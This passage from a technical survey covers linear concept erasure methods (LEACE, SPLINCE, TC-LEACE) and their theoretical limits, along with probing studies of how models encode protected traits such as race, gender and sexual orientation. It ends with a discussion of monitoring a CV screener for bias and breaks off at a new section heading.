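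A Blue applicant with a licence is at (1, 1). The average vector is (0.5, 0.5), each entry has variance 0.25, and the covariance between them is 0.1. Whitening moves the applicant to about (0.845, 0.845), and the direction u, scaled to length one, is about (0.20, 0.98). The applicant's component along u is 1. Undoing the whitening turns that component into (0.2, 0.5), and subtracting it from (1, 1) gives (0.8, 0.5).

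| Applicant | Share of applicants | Vector before | Vector after LEACE | W − 0.4Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue, licence | 35% | (1, 1) | (0.8, 0.5) | 0.6 |
| Blue, no licence | 15% | (0, 1) | (−0.2, 0.5) | −0.4 |
| Green, licence | 15% | (1, 0) | (1.2, 0.5) | 1 |
| Green, no licence | 35% | (0, 0) | (0.2, 0.5) | 0 |

The first entry is now W − 0.4Z + 0.2, and the second is the same for everyone. Up to scaling and shifting, W − 0.4Z is the only linear score that erasure could leave, because a score aW + bZ has zero covariance with Z only if 0.1a + 0.25b = 0, so b = −0.4a. The average of W − 0.4Z is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × (−0.4) = 0.3 among Blues and 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 among Greens. A linear probe trained on these vectors gives every applicant a 50% chance of being Blue.

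Erasure also removes some of the licence information. A linear model could explain all of the variance in W before erasure and 84% afterwards.

### Preserving the covariance with the task

LEACE does not take the task into account. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a method that does, which they first called SPLICE and later SPLINCE. It has two constraints:

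P Cov(X, Z) = 0 and P Cov(X, W) = Cov(X, W)

SPLINCE places two conditions on the matrix. The first is the same as LEACE's, and the second keeps the covariance between the vectors and the task label unchanged. Among the matrices that satisfy both, SPLINCE, like LEACE, uses the one that moves the vectors least. A solution exists as long as the attribute and the task do not lie along the same direction.

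In the original vectors, the first entry is on average 1 higher for people with a licence than for people without one. LEACE shrinks this difference to 0.84, and SPLINCE restores it to 1 by dividing W − 0.4Z by 0.84. This stretches the score but adds no information, so a linear model trained on it still explains 84% of the variance in W.

Holstege and colleagues prove this in general. If two erasers remove the same directions, linear classifiers trained on their outputs make the same predictions, provided the training doesn't penalise large weights. SPLINCE can help when training does penalise large weights, or when nobody retrains the later layers. The second case is usual when a developer erases something inside a finished language model, because its later layers were trained on signals of the original size.

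### What linear guardedness leaves exposed

The four values of W − 0.4Z are all different, so they reveal the group exactly. Anyone who scores 0.6 or −0.4 is Blue, and anyone who scores 1 or 0 is Green. A linear classifier cannot express that rule, but a small neural network could easily learn it.

The guarantee does not cover even a single cut-off applied to the score. If the company interviews everyone who scores above 0.3, it interviews exactly the people with licences, who make up 70% of Blues and 30% of Greens. The erasure has not changed who gets an interview. Belrose and colleagues prove a form of statistical parity, but it applies only to the average of a linear score in each group, not to the share of each group that scores above a threshold. An employer who needs similar selection rates would have to check them separately.

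A classifier trained on erased vectors can also reveal the attribute. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, describe vectors that fall into four clusters, one in each quarter of a plane. Clusters in opposite quarters belong to the same group, and the data are linearly guarded. A classifier with four labels can still identify each vector's quarter, and therefore its group. The last layer of a language model is part of the same kind of classifier, with thousands of possible next words as labels. It may therefore be able to recover an erased attribute, though some researchers had assumed it could not because it is linear.

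Ravfogel and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, the answers of a classifier with only two labels cannot leak a two-valued attribute. These assumptions are stronger than linear guardedness because they also require that a hard cut-off cannot predict the attribute. The licence example fails this requirement, since guessing Blue for everyone above 0.3 is right 70% of the time.

The guarantee also covers only the data used to fit the eraser. In a new sample the group averages will differ slightly from the estimates, and a probe can exploit the difference. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, give a rough upper limit on how well such a probe could do. They measure success by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For vectors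 with d entries, n fitting examples and a share p in the group, the limit is about

Φ(√((d − 1) / (2np(1 − p))))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 768 entries and 10,000 examples split evenly between the groups, this gives 0.65. With 100,000 examples it gives 0.55. Rare groups do worse, which is awkward when the attribute is a minority religion or an uncommon disability.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that a developer cannot, in general, also block nonlinear classifiers without damaging the vectors, unless the developer knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the vector could encode the attribute like an encrypted message, which neither an eraser nor an attacker could find. More recent results are more encouraging. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) shows that a representation guards against nonlinear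 classifiers if it is independent of the attribute and the original vector can be rebuilt from the representation and the attribute together. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) reports a nonlinear eraser that keeps more useful information than earlier ones, though it still loses some.

### How much information perfect erasure can keep

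Perfect erasure means that X′ contains no information about Z, so no classifier could recover the attribute from X′ alone. In *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025) study how much information about the original vector X can survive such erasure. The entropy H(X) is the average number of bits needed to identify X, and H(X|Z) is the average number still needed once Z is known. The mutual information I(X′; X) is the number of bits that X′ provides about X.

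Their bound is

I(X′; X) ≤ H(X|Z)

The paper calls the attribute A rather than Z, so it writes the cap as H(X|A). The proof starts from the fact that the eraser works from X alone, so Z adds no information about X′ once X is known. Therefore I(X′; X) = I(X′; Z) + I(X′; X|Z). Perfect erasure makes I(X′; Z) zero, and the remaining term cannot exceed H(X|Z).

A two-valued attribute contains at most one bit, so erasing it lowers the cap by at most one bit, which is a small reduction for a rich representation. If a model gave a different vector to each of a million equally likely CVs, H(X) would be about 20 bits, and the cap after erasing gender would be about 19.

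A developer who accepts some leakage can keep more information. An eraser that keeps u bits about X must leak at least u − H(X|Z) bits about the attribute Z. In the licence example, H(X) is 1.88 bits and H(X|Z) is 0.88 bits, so keeping 1.5 bits means leaking at least 0.62 of the one bit that identifies the group.

Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the eraser has no access to the attribute itself, that there are finitely many possible vectors and groups, and that there are more possible vectors than groups. They also assume that no vector can occur in more than one group, so the original vector always identifies the group. Reaching the cap also requires the groups to have matching distributions, meaning the same number of possible vectors with the same set of probabilities. If the groups do not match, perfect erasure is still possible, but it keeps less than the cap. Finding the best way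 to pair up the vectors is then computationally hard, although a fast approximation comes within about half a bit in each pairing of two distributions. The eraser also needs to know the distributions, which a developer would have to estimate from samples.

The licence example meets all these conditions. Each group has two possible vectors, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. A perfect eraser can output 1 for Blues with a licence and Greens without one, and 0 for everyone else. Seventy per cent of each group gets a 1, so the output carries no information about the group, and it keeps the full 0.88 bits. But 70% of people with licences and 70% of people without them also get a 1. The output is therefore useless to the company even though it reaches the theoretical maximum, because the bound measures information about the whole vector rather than about the task.

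Other bounds concern the task. If X′ reveals nothing about the group, any predictor that uses only X′ must label the same share, r, of Blues and Greens as able to drive. Since 70% of Blues and 30% of Greens can drive, the error rate among Blues is at least the distance between r and 0.7, and among Greens it is at least the distance between r and 0.3. These add up to at least 0.4, so at least one group has an error rate of 20% or more. Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved the general version in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*. It implies that at least one group's error rate is at least half the gap in base rates, as Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) note in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations*.

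### Imputation and conditional leakage

Anyone who knows an applicant has a licence can guess that the applicant is Blue and be right 70% of the time. No change to the vectors can prevent this as long as they still show who has a licence. He et al. call this kind of guess imputation and distinguish it from conditional leakage, which is information about the attribute that remains among people with the same task label. They argue that an eraser should target conditional leakage, because imputation follows from information the recipient is supposed to have.

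Their setting is medical. A hospital shares vectors computed from X-rays so that others can train a diagnostic model, and wants to hide other facts about the patients. Let β be the difference between the groups in how often the task label is positive, here 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Someone who knows only the task label can reach an AUROC of at most

0.5 + |β|/2

This imputation ceiling is 0.7 in the example. An attack on the vectors that beats the ceiling proves conditional leakage, but one that falls short does not rule it out. Across all applicants, W − 0.4Z has an AUROC of 0.49 for group membership, which is close to chance, but among people with licences it separates the two groups perfectly, because every Blue scores 0.6 and every Green scores 1.

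He and colleagues prove that linear erasure makes this kind of leak unavoidable whenever the task and the attribute are associated. Suppose a linear score had no conditional leakage on average. Its mean would be g₁ for both Blues and Greens with licences, and g₀ for both groups without them. Its overall mean would then be 0.7g₁ + 0.3g₀ among Blues and 0.3g₁ + 0.7g₀ among Greens, a difference of 0.4(g₁ − g₀), or β(g₁ − g₀) in general. Linear guardedness across the whole population requires this difference to be zero, so g₁ must equal g₀. The score would then no longer distinguish, on average, people who can drive from people who cannot.

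An eraser that makes Z linearly unpredictable across the population must therefore either destroy the linear task signal or leave Z partly predictable among people with the same task label. LEACE deducted 0.4 from every Blue's licence score to equalise the group averages, and this deduction reveals who is Blue among people with licences. SPLINCE has the same problem because it satisfies the same population-wide constraint.

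A stronger eraser does not avoid the conflict either. In *The Pokémon Theorem*, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026) prove that when base rates differ, a score that has the same distribution in both groups, overall and within each outcome, carries no information about the outcome. The proof uses the same argument, with whole distributions in place of averages. The perfect eraser above shows one form of the conflict. Its output alone reveals nothing about the group, but anyone who also knows whether the applicant can drive can identify the group exactly. They add that features which hide the group only partially can keep some predictive signal, and that a larger difference in base rates makes the tradeoff worse.

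*The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) considers every attribute at once. It shows that, in realistic settings where the task label is uncertain, any representation useful for the task must leak information about something other than the task.

### Erasing within each task label

Task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), a variant proposed by He and colleagues, measures the covariance between the vectors and the attribute separately among people with W = 1 and people with W = 0, whitens as before, and projects out both directions. It removes at most two directions, where LEACE removes one. The developer needs labels for W and Z to fit the eraser, but can then apply one fixed formula to every new vector without labels.

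In the licence example, both covariances lie along the same direction, that of the second entry. TC-LEACE leaves W alone and replaces Z with 0.3 + 0.4W, the chance that a person is Blue given their licence status. The vectors then contain licence status and what it implies about the group, but nothing else about the group. A linear probe could still use them to predict the group, because TC-LEACE gives up population-wide guardedness by design.

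The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals past treatment. About 88% of images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of images without one. These rates put the imputation ceiling at 0.886. The attackers knew the tube status of some patients and trained classifiers to predict it for the rest. The figures below are AUROCs for vectors from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays.

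| | Original vectors | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: find the tube, all images | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Attack: find the tube, same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Task: detect pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Task: detect pneumothorax, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

LEACE passed two common checks. A linear probe scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data, as it must, and the attack on all images stayed below the ceiling. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the attackers could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. LEACE also made the linear diagnostic classifier perform much worse. TC-LEACE avoided about three quarters of that loss, with almost the same conditional leakage. An auditor who looked only at the attack on all images would have wrongly concluded that TC-LEACE leaked more.

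The theory predicts that erasure will most impair the detection of pneumothorax in patients with tubes, because LEACE has to lower their pneumothorax scores relative to everyone else's to equalise the averages. The linear classifier's AUROC for telling treated pneumothorax from images with neither condition fell from about 0.95 to 0.61, while for untreated pneumothorax it fell only from 0.89 to 0.81. If a disease were more common in one racial group, erasing race from a hospital's vectors could make the disease harder to detect in that group through the same mechanism.

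Neither method stopped neural networks from recovering the attribute, and part of the remaining leakage came from fitting the eraser on different patients. When He and colleagues fitted it on the released vectors themselves, a linear attacker given the diagnosis scored 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, but 0.502 and 0.483 after TC-LEACE, which agrees with the theorem. They also tested a published method that uses each patient's own label to subtract the average effect of the attribute from that patient's vector. Across three image models, this made the tube easier to detect, raising a neural network's AUROC within diagnosis groups by 0.066 to 0.142 compared with the original vectors. The reason is the same as in the licence example, where a deduction made only for Blues marks them out among people who can drive.

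The chest X-rays provide only one pair of traits, and each test set had only 34 images with a tube but no pneumothorax. To see whether the pattern holds more widely, the researchers used CelebA, which has 202,599 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 traits. They tested 85 pairs, such as smiling as the task and high cheekbones as the attribute, with vectors from four image models. After LEACE, the average AUROC within task labels was between 0.860 and 0.900, and between 91.5% and 97.3% of the original conditional leakage remained. A linear attacker given only the vectors scored about 0.55 on new photographs, so most of this leakage was nonlinear.

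TC-LEACE helped much less on CelebA, because most of the pairs were only weakly associated. In the most strongly associated third, it removed about two thirds of the loss that LEACE caused in comparisons across groups, but in the weakest third it did very slightly worse than LEACE. Over all 85 pairs, its advantage did not pass the statistical test the researchers had fixed in advance, after correction for twelve tests. Their formula for predicting the loss from LEACE used only measurements from before erasure and explained between 92% and 96% of the variation in that loss between pairs, so a developer could estimate much of the damage before erasing anything.

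The case for TC-LEACE depends on whether the recipient ought to learn the task label. That holds for a diagnosis but may not hold for a record of past hiring decisions. If the label W recorded whom prejudiced managers had hired, and they had hired 60% of Blues but 30% of equally qualified Greens, TC-LEACE would preserve that gap as part of the task. LEACE would at least equalise the groups' average scores, although applying a cut-off to those scores could still bring the gap back.

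## What probing studies find inside models

The erasure theorems assume that a developer already knows which attributes the vectors contain. In a working model, researchers have to find this out. They can study which inputs activate individual entries of a vector, or train probes on the whole vector.

### Neurons for protected traits

CLIP is a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions. In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied individual neurons in the part of CLIP that processes images. They looked for the photographs and printed words that most raised each neuron's value, and they generated artificial images that did the same. They could interpret 76% of a sample of 50 neurons. Many neurons responded to one idea in several forms. A Spider-Man neuron, for example, responded to photographs of people in costume, comic drawings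 and the printed word "spider".

Goh and colleagues list CLIP neurons related to protected characteristics: age, gender, race, religion, sexual orientation, disability, pregnancy and parenthood. One, which they call the LGBT neuron, responded to the Pride flag, rainbows and images of words like "LGBT". Weight is not on the list, but the list covers only protected characteristics, so CLIP may well have a neuron for weight that nobody reported.

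Ethnicity showed up mainly in neurons for regions of the world, which made up roughly 4% of the total. These responded to place names, architecture, clothing, local scripts and the faces of a region's most common ethnic group. For one neuron that responded most strongly to the word "Ghana", the researchers labelled more than 400 images without knowing how strongly each one activated it. The strongest activations came from flags and country names, while middling activations, which are much more common, came mostly from people of African descent. The researchers suggest this is because any picture of a person gives weak evidence about the region, while a flag is rare but gives strong evidence. A developer who deleted this neuron to stop CLIP registering ethnicity would also delete some of what the model has learned about Ghana.

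Another neuron responded to words such as "depression" and "therapy" and to the insults "insane" and "psycho". That link is useful for moderation, where a system has to recognise that "psycho" can be an insult about mental illness, but not for hiring.

The most troubling association was between Islam and terrorism. To measure it, the researchers made images of written words, took CLIP's vector for each image, and subtracted the average vector for 10,000 English words. They calculated the cosine similarity between pairs of words, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. "Terrorist" and "Muslims" scored 0.52, higher than "Terrorist" scored with any other word that did not contain "terror". Without the subtraction, "Terrorism" and "Muslim" score about 0.98, but many harmless pairs would score similarly because all the images show black text on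 a white background.

Goh and colleagues call such neurons a warning sign of possible bias, but they do not think having them makes a network prejudiced. They suggest that a neuron for hateful content could even help the model match a hateful image with a caption that refutes it. This seems a fair reading of their evidence, because they recorded what made each neuron respond but did not test whether the terrorism neuron changed how any later system treated Muslims.

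### Sexual orientation from faces

A model that recognises a Pride flag has a concept of homosexuality, but there is much weaker evidence that a model can attribute homosexuality to a stranger from their face. Wang and Kosinski suggested in a much-criticised study that neural networks might be able to infer sexual orientation from facial structure. They used photographs from a dating site, and critics replied that people choose and pose for such photographs, so gay and straight users might differ in grooming, glasses or camera angle even if their faces had the same range of shapes. Goh and colleagues describe the claim as thoroughly rebutted and say they saw no evidence of CLIP making such inferences.

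The dispute is about what the classifier detected. If a classifier can separate two groups in one collection of photographs, the photographs differ somehow, but finding out how takes further tests. Such a classifier could do harm despite the rebuttal. One that picked up on grooming could expose a man who had posted that kind of photograph without telling anyone he was gay, and a wrong guess could put a straight man in danger in some countries.

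Activation of the LGBT neuron doesn't establish a person's sexuality either, because the neuron would respond to a photograph of a straight shopkeeper with a rainbow flag in the shop window.

### Race in medical images

The evidence is more robust for race in medical images. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) found that neural networks could accurately predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays and other scans alone, which human experts are not thought to be able to do. The networks stayed accurate across clinical settings, types of scan and patient populations.

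The researchers looked for an explanation and mostly failed to find one. They considered body size, since average build could differ between groups, and disease, but neither strongly predicted racial group in the three chest X-ray datasets they checked. Equipment is also an unlikely explanation, because in two of the datasets all patients were scanned in the same places and by the same process. The researchers accept that many weak features in combination might account for part of the result.

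Ultrasound videos of the heart gave a different result. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks predicted age and sex accurately from these videos, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate and did not transfer well. The experiments suggest that the networks inferred race from other characteristics that happened to differ between racial groups. Suppose that high blood pressure is more common among the Black patients at one hospital. A network that detects its effects on the heart can guess race better than chance there, but it will do worse at a hospital where Black patients and other patients have similar blood pressure. He and colleagues would call this imputation, and no eraser could prevent it without also removing information about blood pressure.

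In both studies, the researchers trained networks to predict race, so the results show what information the images contain. A network trained to detect pneumonia from the same images may also compute race, but its diagnosis would not necessarily depend on it. A gap in accuracy between Black and White patients would not prove that the diagnosis depends on race, because the groups could also differ in how often they have the disease or how advanced it is. A direct test would be to change the information about race in the network's vectors, keep everything else the same as far as possible, and check whether the diagnosis changes.

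Details that doctors overlook can also help patients. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* mentions networks that predicted patients' pain levels from knee X-rays, which offered a way to reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain. Removing everything that correlated with race from such a network might also remove the signs of that pain.

### Probes for the traits of chatbot users

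In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status from Llama-2-Chat's internal vectors as it processed conversations. The probes were part of a dashboard meant to give users more insight and control. The probes used to read these traits were 94% to 98% accurate, but a language model had written the conversations to reflect those traits.

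Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, point out that the model which wrote those conversations conveyed the traits mostly through stereotypes, making it impossible to isolate the effect of stereotypes on the chatbot. They therefore built 14,000 conversations from templates to control exactly what the simulated user disclosed. Each began with an introduction that either stated the user's age, gender, race or socio-economic status or gave no such information. The user then made six rounds of requests about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some requests were neutral, such as asking what else to try for someone who likes bread. Others replaced bread with a stereotypical item, such as miso soup for Asian users.

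They trained their probes only on the introductions and included a "no information" category. They then applied the probes at later points in the conversation, after adding the words "I think the race of this user is" to the text. By the end of conversations with stereotypically Asian content, the probe for Gemma 2 9B predicted an Asian user 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and 0%.

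When the simulated user asked directly, with questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group no more than 2% of the time. Some models revealed more when asked indirectly. After one conversation with stereotypically Asian content, the user asked for a story about attending a festival from their own culture, and Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

Even when users stated their identity, the probes sometimes predicted a different one. For non-binary users, and for White users who discussed interests stereotypically associated with another group, Gemma's probe predicted the stereotyped group more often than the stated one. Llama retained stated identities best, but its probe still predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

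These results may mean that Gemma inferred the user was Asian, or only that its vectors registered a conversation about Asian food. The probe was trained on introductions in which the user's race and the topic of race always appeared together, which gave it no basis for distinguishing them. The added words also prompt a guess that the model might not otherwise have made. The festival story supports the reading that Gemma inferred the user's race, but the request itself required some assumption about the user's culture.

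The researchers also added the probe's weights to the models' vectors to push them towards a chosen group. When the user had stated a group, this made the answers mention it more often, so the probe's direction can affect what the model writes. Pushing towards "no information" worked less well, as the models then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect questions.

### Real conversations

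*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) examines how well models identify users from real conversations with chatbots. It uses 8,011 conversations from the PRISM dataset and 26,521 from another dataset. All the participants had reported their own demographic details.

The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model, to guess seven traits of the PRISM users. It beat the baseline of always naming the most common group on only two traits, gender and English proficiency. For ethnicity, it scored 68.4, below the baseline of 73.2. Probes on two smaller models slightly beat such baselines in some later layers. The best probes reached an F1 score of about 0.7 at distinguishing between two equally common groups.

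Next, the researchers added questions to the end of each conversation and measured how the answers varied. The questions covered salaries, benefits, medical care, law and politics, with 50 in each area. A model's average recommended salary differed by up to $20,000 between two conversations. The significant differences between demographic groups were much smaller, averaging $342 and never exceeding $883 for the two groups furthest apart. In each of the other four areas, even these two groups received different answers to at most two of the 50 questions.

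The topic of the conversation predicted the answers much better than the user's demographics did. Talking about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, and talking about budgets or looking for a job lowered it. Gemma's recommendations to two users who discussed different topics differed by $1,677 on average if the users belonged to the same demographic group and by $1,681 if they did not. For two users who discussed the same topic, the figures were $1,483 and $1,508.

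People from different groups talk about different things. Younger users are more likely to ask about job searches, which helps explain why models recommended slightly lower salaries to them. Users in Europe and the Americas are more likely to discuss pets, and models more often tell people who discuss pets to see a doctor. When the researchers controlled for topic, the influence of demographic traits fell by about 15%. Topic is therefore a partial proxy for these traits, much as a postcode can be. Erasing ethnicity from the vectors would not stop a model from treating job-seekers differently. Telling it to ignore the user's characteristics would not either, since that worked only for political questions.

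The same study found that models gave more liberal answers to political questions after users brought up the LGBTQ+ community. Neither dataset records users' sexual orientation, so the data don't show whether gay users received different answers. A straight user who asked about a male friend's wedding to another man might well have received the same more liberal answers.

These findings don't necessarily conflict with the shifts in film recommendations that Yan, Wu and Le found, because those researchers planted cues, such as the Kwanzaa celebration, that are less common in ordinary conversations. The datasets are also limited because participants came from data-labelling platforms, many started from a set prompt, and the added questions were unrelated to their conversations. People who spend months using a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations probably reveal much more about themselves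 than people do in a single chat.

### How much of a probe's score comes from the wording

Garg (2026) argues in *How High Is 0.6?* that even a probing accuracy of 0.98 does not show much about whether a model has formed a detailed picture of its user unless we know how well a much simpler method would do with the same text. In October 2026, Garg reanalysed four well-known sets of probing results, including those of Chen and colleagues.

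The method compares each probe with a floor and a ceiling. For the user traits, the floor is the score of a classifier that sees only n-grams, which are short sequences of words or characters, and has no access to the language model. The ceiling is the best score that the full input would allow. Garg then calculates how much of the gap between them the probe covers:

U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

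Suppose a probe scores 0.96 and the ceiling is 1. If the floor is 0.5, the probe covers 92% of the gap between floor and ceiling. If the floor is 0.95, it covers only 20%, and with a few hundred test conversations, its 0.01 lead over the floor could easily be chance.

| What the probe predicts | Measure | Floor from text alone | Published probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traits of role-played chatbot users | Accuracy | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |
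| Locations of places in New York City | Share of variance explained | 0.33 | 0.22–0.36 |
| Whether a Spanish–English translation is correct, after training on comparisons of numbers | Accuracy | 0.49 | 0.97 |

Every published probe for reading user traits scored within the margin of error of the floor, and a second set, meant for controlling the model, scored below it, so simple word patterns account for the published accuracies. The last row of the table shows a comparison that favours the probe. Word patterns in statements about numbers are useless for judging translations, so a probe that succeeds at both must have found something more general in the model's vectors.

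Garg concludes that the results for user traits neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user. They cannot rule one out because everything in a model's vectors comes from its input. If the text plainly reveals a trait, a probe can score highly whether the model represents the trait or merely passes on the wording. The reanalysis also leaves open whether the model uses the information. It does refute the common argument that a high probe score is enough to show that the chatbot has inferred who it is talking to.

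This criticism applies less to the miso soup experiments. Their probes were trained on introductions that named the group, then tested on conversations about food and hobbies. A word-counting classifier trained on the same introductions would have no data on "miso", so it would probably score close to chance, although nobody seems to have tested this.

If a basic classifier can infer a user's age and education from the words alone, so can anyone with the transcript, which is bad for privacy. Erasing these traits from the chatbot's vectors would protect the user from the chatbot's decisions but not from a data broker who obtained the text.

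Probes for sensitive attributes often fail when they are applied to new datasets. In *Evaluating Concept Discovery Methods for Sensitive Attributes in Language Models*, Schröder, Schulz and Hammer trained simple linear classifiers on vectors from several language models. Classifiers that learned gender from a set of short biographies reached an F1 score of 0.91 on other biographies from the same set, but those that learned it from other datasets reached only 0.45 on the biographies. Classifiers that learned race from other datasets scored 0.08 on tweets in African American or White English. The researchers explain that these classifiers had learned to detect mentions of race, so they failed on tweets that signalled race only through the writer's dialect.

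### Longer reasoning on counter-stereotypical items

Many newer models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The length of this reasoning could reveal associations that don't appear in the answer, and researchers can measure it without access to the model's vectors. *When AI Hesitates* (Lai, 2026) describes an experiment of this kind that Lee and Lai published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. They based it on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words or images as quickly as they can. In one round, White people and good things go to one side of the screen, and Black people and bad things go to the other. Another round reverses the pairings. People are usually much slower in the reversed round, which many psychologists interpret as a sign of implicit bias.

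Lee and Lai gave reasoning models similar sorting rules and counted the tokens each model generated before its answer. The models generated more tokens when the information went against a common stereotype than when it confirmed one. This suggests that the associations remain in models whose final answers look fair. If safety training had simply made the models wary of stereotypes, they might have generated more tokens for the stereotypical pairings instead.

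It is uncertain how far the comparison with people holds. Biswas (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argues that treating these tokens as showing how a model thinks leads to questionable research. Counting tokens is safer than trusting their content, but calling the count "effort" still assumes a resemblance to human thought. Psychologists also disagree about the human test. Dolan (2026), in *New study challenges the core assumption…*, reports an analysis of 109,000 test sessions on 39 topics, which suggests that people's scores depend more on their conscious efforts to avoid mistakes than on automatic prejudice.

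Longer reasoning may also reduce bias. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used a related test in which a model assigns each word in a list to one of two groups. The score is the sum of the shares of words assigned in line with the stereotype in each of two categories, minus 1. A model that gave 80% of the negative words to the stigmatised group and 70% of the positive words to the other group would score 0.5, and one that assigned words evenly would score zero. Turning on reasoning lowered the scores in some cases. The extra tokens that Lee and Lai counted could therefore sometimes help a model avoid a biased answer. An employer who penalised long reasoning as a sign of prejudice might make the decisions worse.

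### What a monitor would have to do

A company that leaves its CV screener's internal representation of ethnicity in place could monitor the screener with a probe. The simplest monitor would read the vector for the last token of each CV and raise an alarm when the probe detected an ethnicity. But any CV that lists Malay among the candidate's languages could trigger the alarm, even if the screener treated the candidate fairly.

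Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, show why the presence of demographic information inside a model is a poor signal of harm. They switched off selected features in Gemma-2-9B, which reduced its stereotypes about race, gender and professions without making it worse at recognising demographic groups from names. A monitor that detected only the presence of demographic information could have flagged the model just as often after the change.

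A more useful monitor would check whether decisions vary with the attribute. Across several thousand CVs, the company could compare interview rates for similarly qualified candidates with high and low probe scores. If it found a gap, it could edit the vectors along the attribute's direction and rerun the same CVs. A change in the decisions would show that the direction affects them, but it would show that ethnicity is responsible only if the edit left other information unchanged.

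The monitor would also have to outperform simpler methods. One is a classifier that reads the CV's text directly, which Garg uses as a baseline. Another is to swap the cues in invented CVs and compare the screener's answers, as Tan and colleagues did. If either method finds the same problems, the company gains little by looking inside the model.

The best reason to look inside models is that output tests can miss demographic associations. Fuentes and Mueller added descriptions such as "For reference, I'm a…" to questions and compared the expertise that the model's vectors attributed to the user with the reading level of its answers. They concluded that behavioural tests underestimate these associations. In their hiring test, they detected differences only inside the model, so an alert from an internal monitor could have been an early warning or a false alarm. A developer would have to test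 the screening model under other prompts to find out which. The model's written reasoning is unlikely to help, because bias can go unmentioned there too.

Errors in the probe can hide discrimination as well. Suppose 3% of 1,000 applicants belong to a minority religion, and the probe is right about 90% of members and 90% of everyone else. It flags 27 of the 30 members but also 97 other people, so only 22% of the people it flags belong to the religion. Now suppose the screener is biased and interviews 20% of members and 40% of other applicants. If the probe's errors are unrelated to the decisions, the interview rate is about 36% for people it flags and 40% for people it doesn't. The measured gap is about four percentage points instead of 20, and the company could easily dismiss it as chance.

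The main ethical objection is that monitoring itself infers sensitive facts about people. In the same example, the company now has a file that labels 124 applicants as members of a minority religion, and most of the labels are wrong. Even a correct label could do serious harm if it concerned sexual orientation, because the applicant may have told nobody. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández argue that users should know when a model infers their identity and should control whether and how it affects the answers. A hidden monitor would deny users that knowledge, even if it was meant to protect them.

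Storing a probe's result as a label adds risk, even if, as supporters of monitoring can reply, the probe only reads information the model has already computed. A label in a database can leak or reach a court, while a pattern in a vector disappears when the model finishes with the CV, unless someone saves it. In the EU, the company would probably also have to meet the strict conditions of Article 4a.

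The company can reduce the risk by keeping only group totals and deleting individual scores, or by running the monitor on invented CVs. Invented CVs expose nobody, but the research on chatbots suggests that probes perform much better on synthetic text than on real people's writing. Using volunteers who report their own traits, as the PRISM participants did, would avoid both the guessing and the artificial text. The company could then compare interview rates between groups directly and use the probe to look for where in the model a difference arises. It would still need enough volunteers from small groups, and people with the most to lose from disclosure are probably the least likely to sign up.

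## What erasure experiments remove and what they leave

A company could try to erase ethnicity from its CV screener's vectors instead of monitoring the screener for ethnicity. To test an erasure method, researchers usually run a finished model on thousands of labelled texts or images, save the vector for each one, and fit the eraser to some of those vectors. Then they train a new probe to predict the attribute from the erased vectors and score it on examples they held back. They also train a classifier for a useful task, such as predicting a person's profession, to see how much the erasure has damaged the vectors.

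An eraser should lower the probe's accuracy to the share of the largest group. If 54% of the people in a dataset are men, a probe that has learned nothing can always predict "man" and be right 54% of the time. A probe that scores 60% has recovered some information about the attribute, which researchers report as six points of leakage. Most erasers can be made stronger or weaker, and stronger settings usually reduce accuracy on the task more. A fair comparison between erasers therefore holds either leakage or lost accuracy fixed.

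### Biographies, tweets and faces

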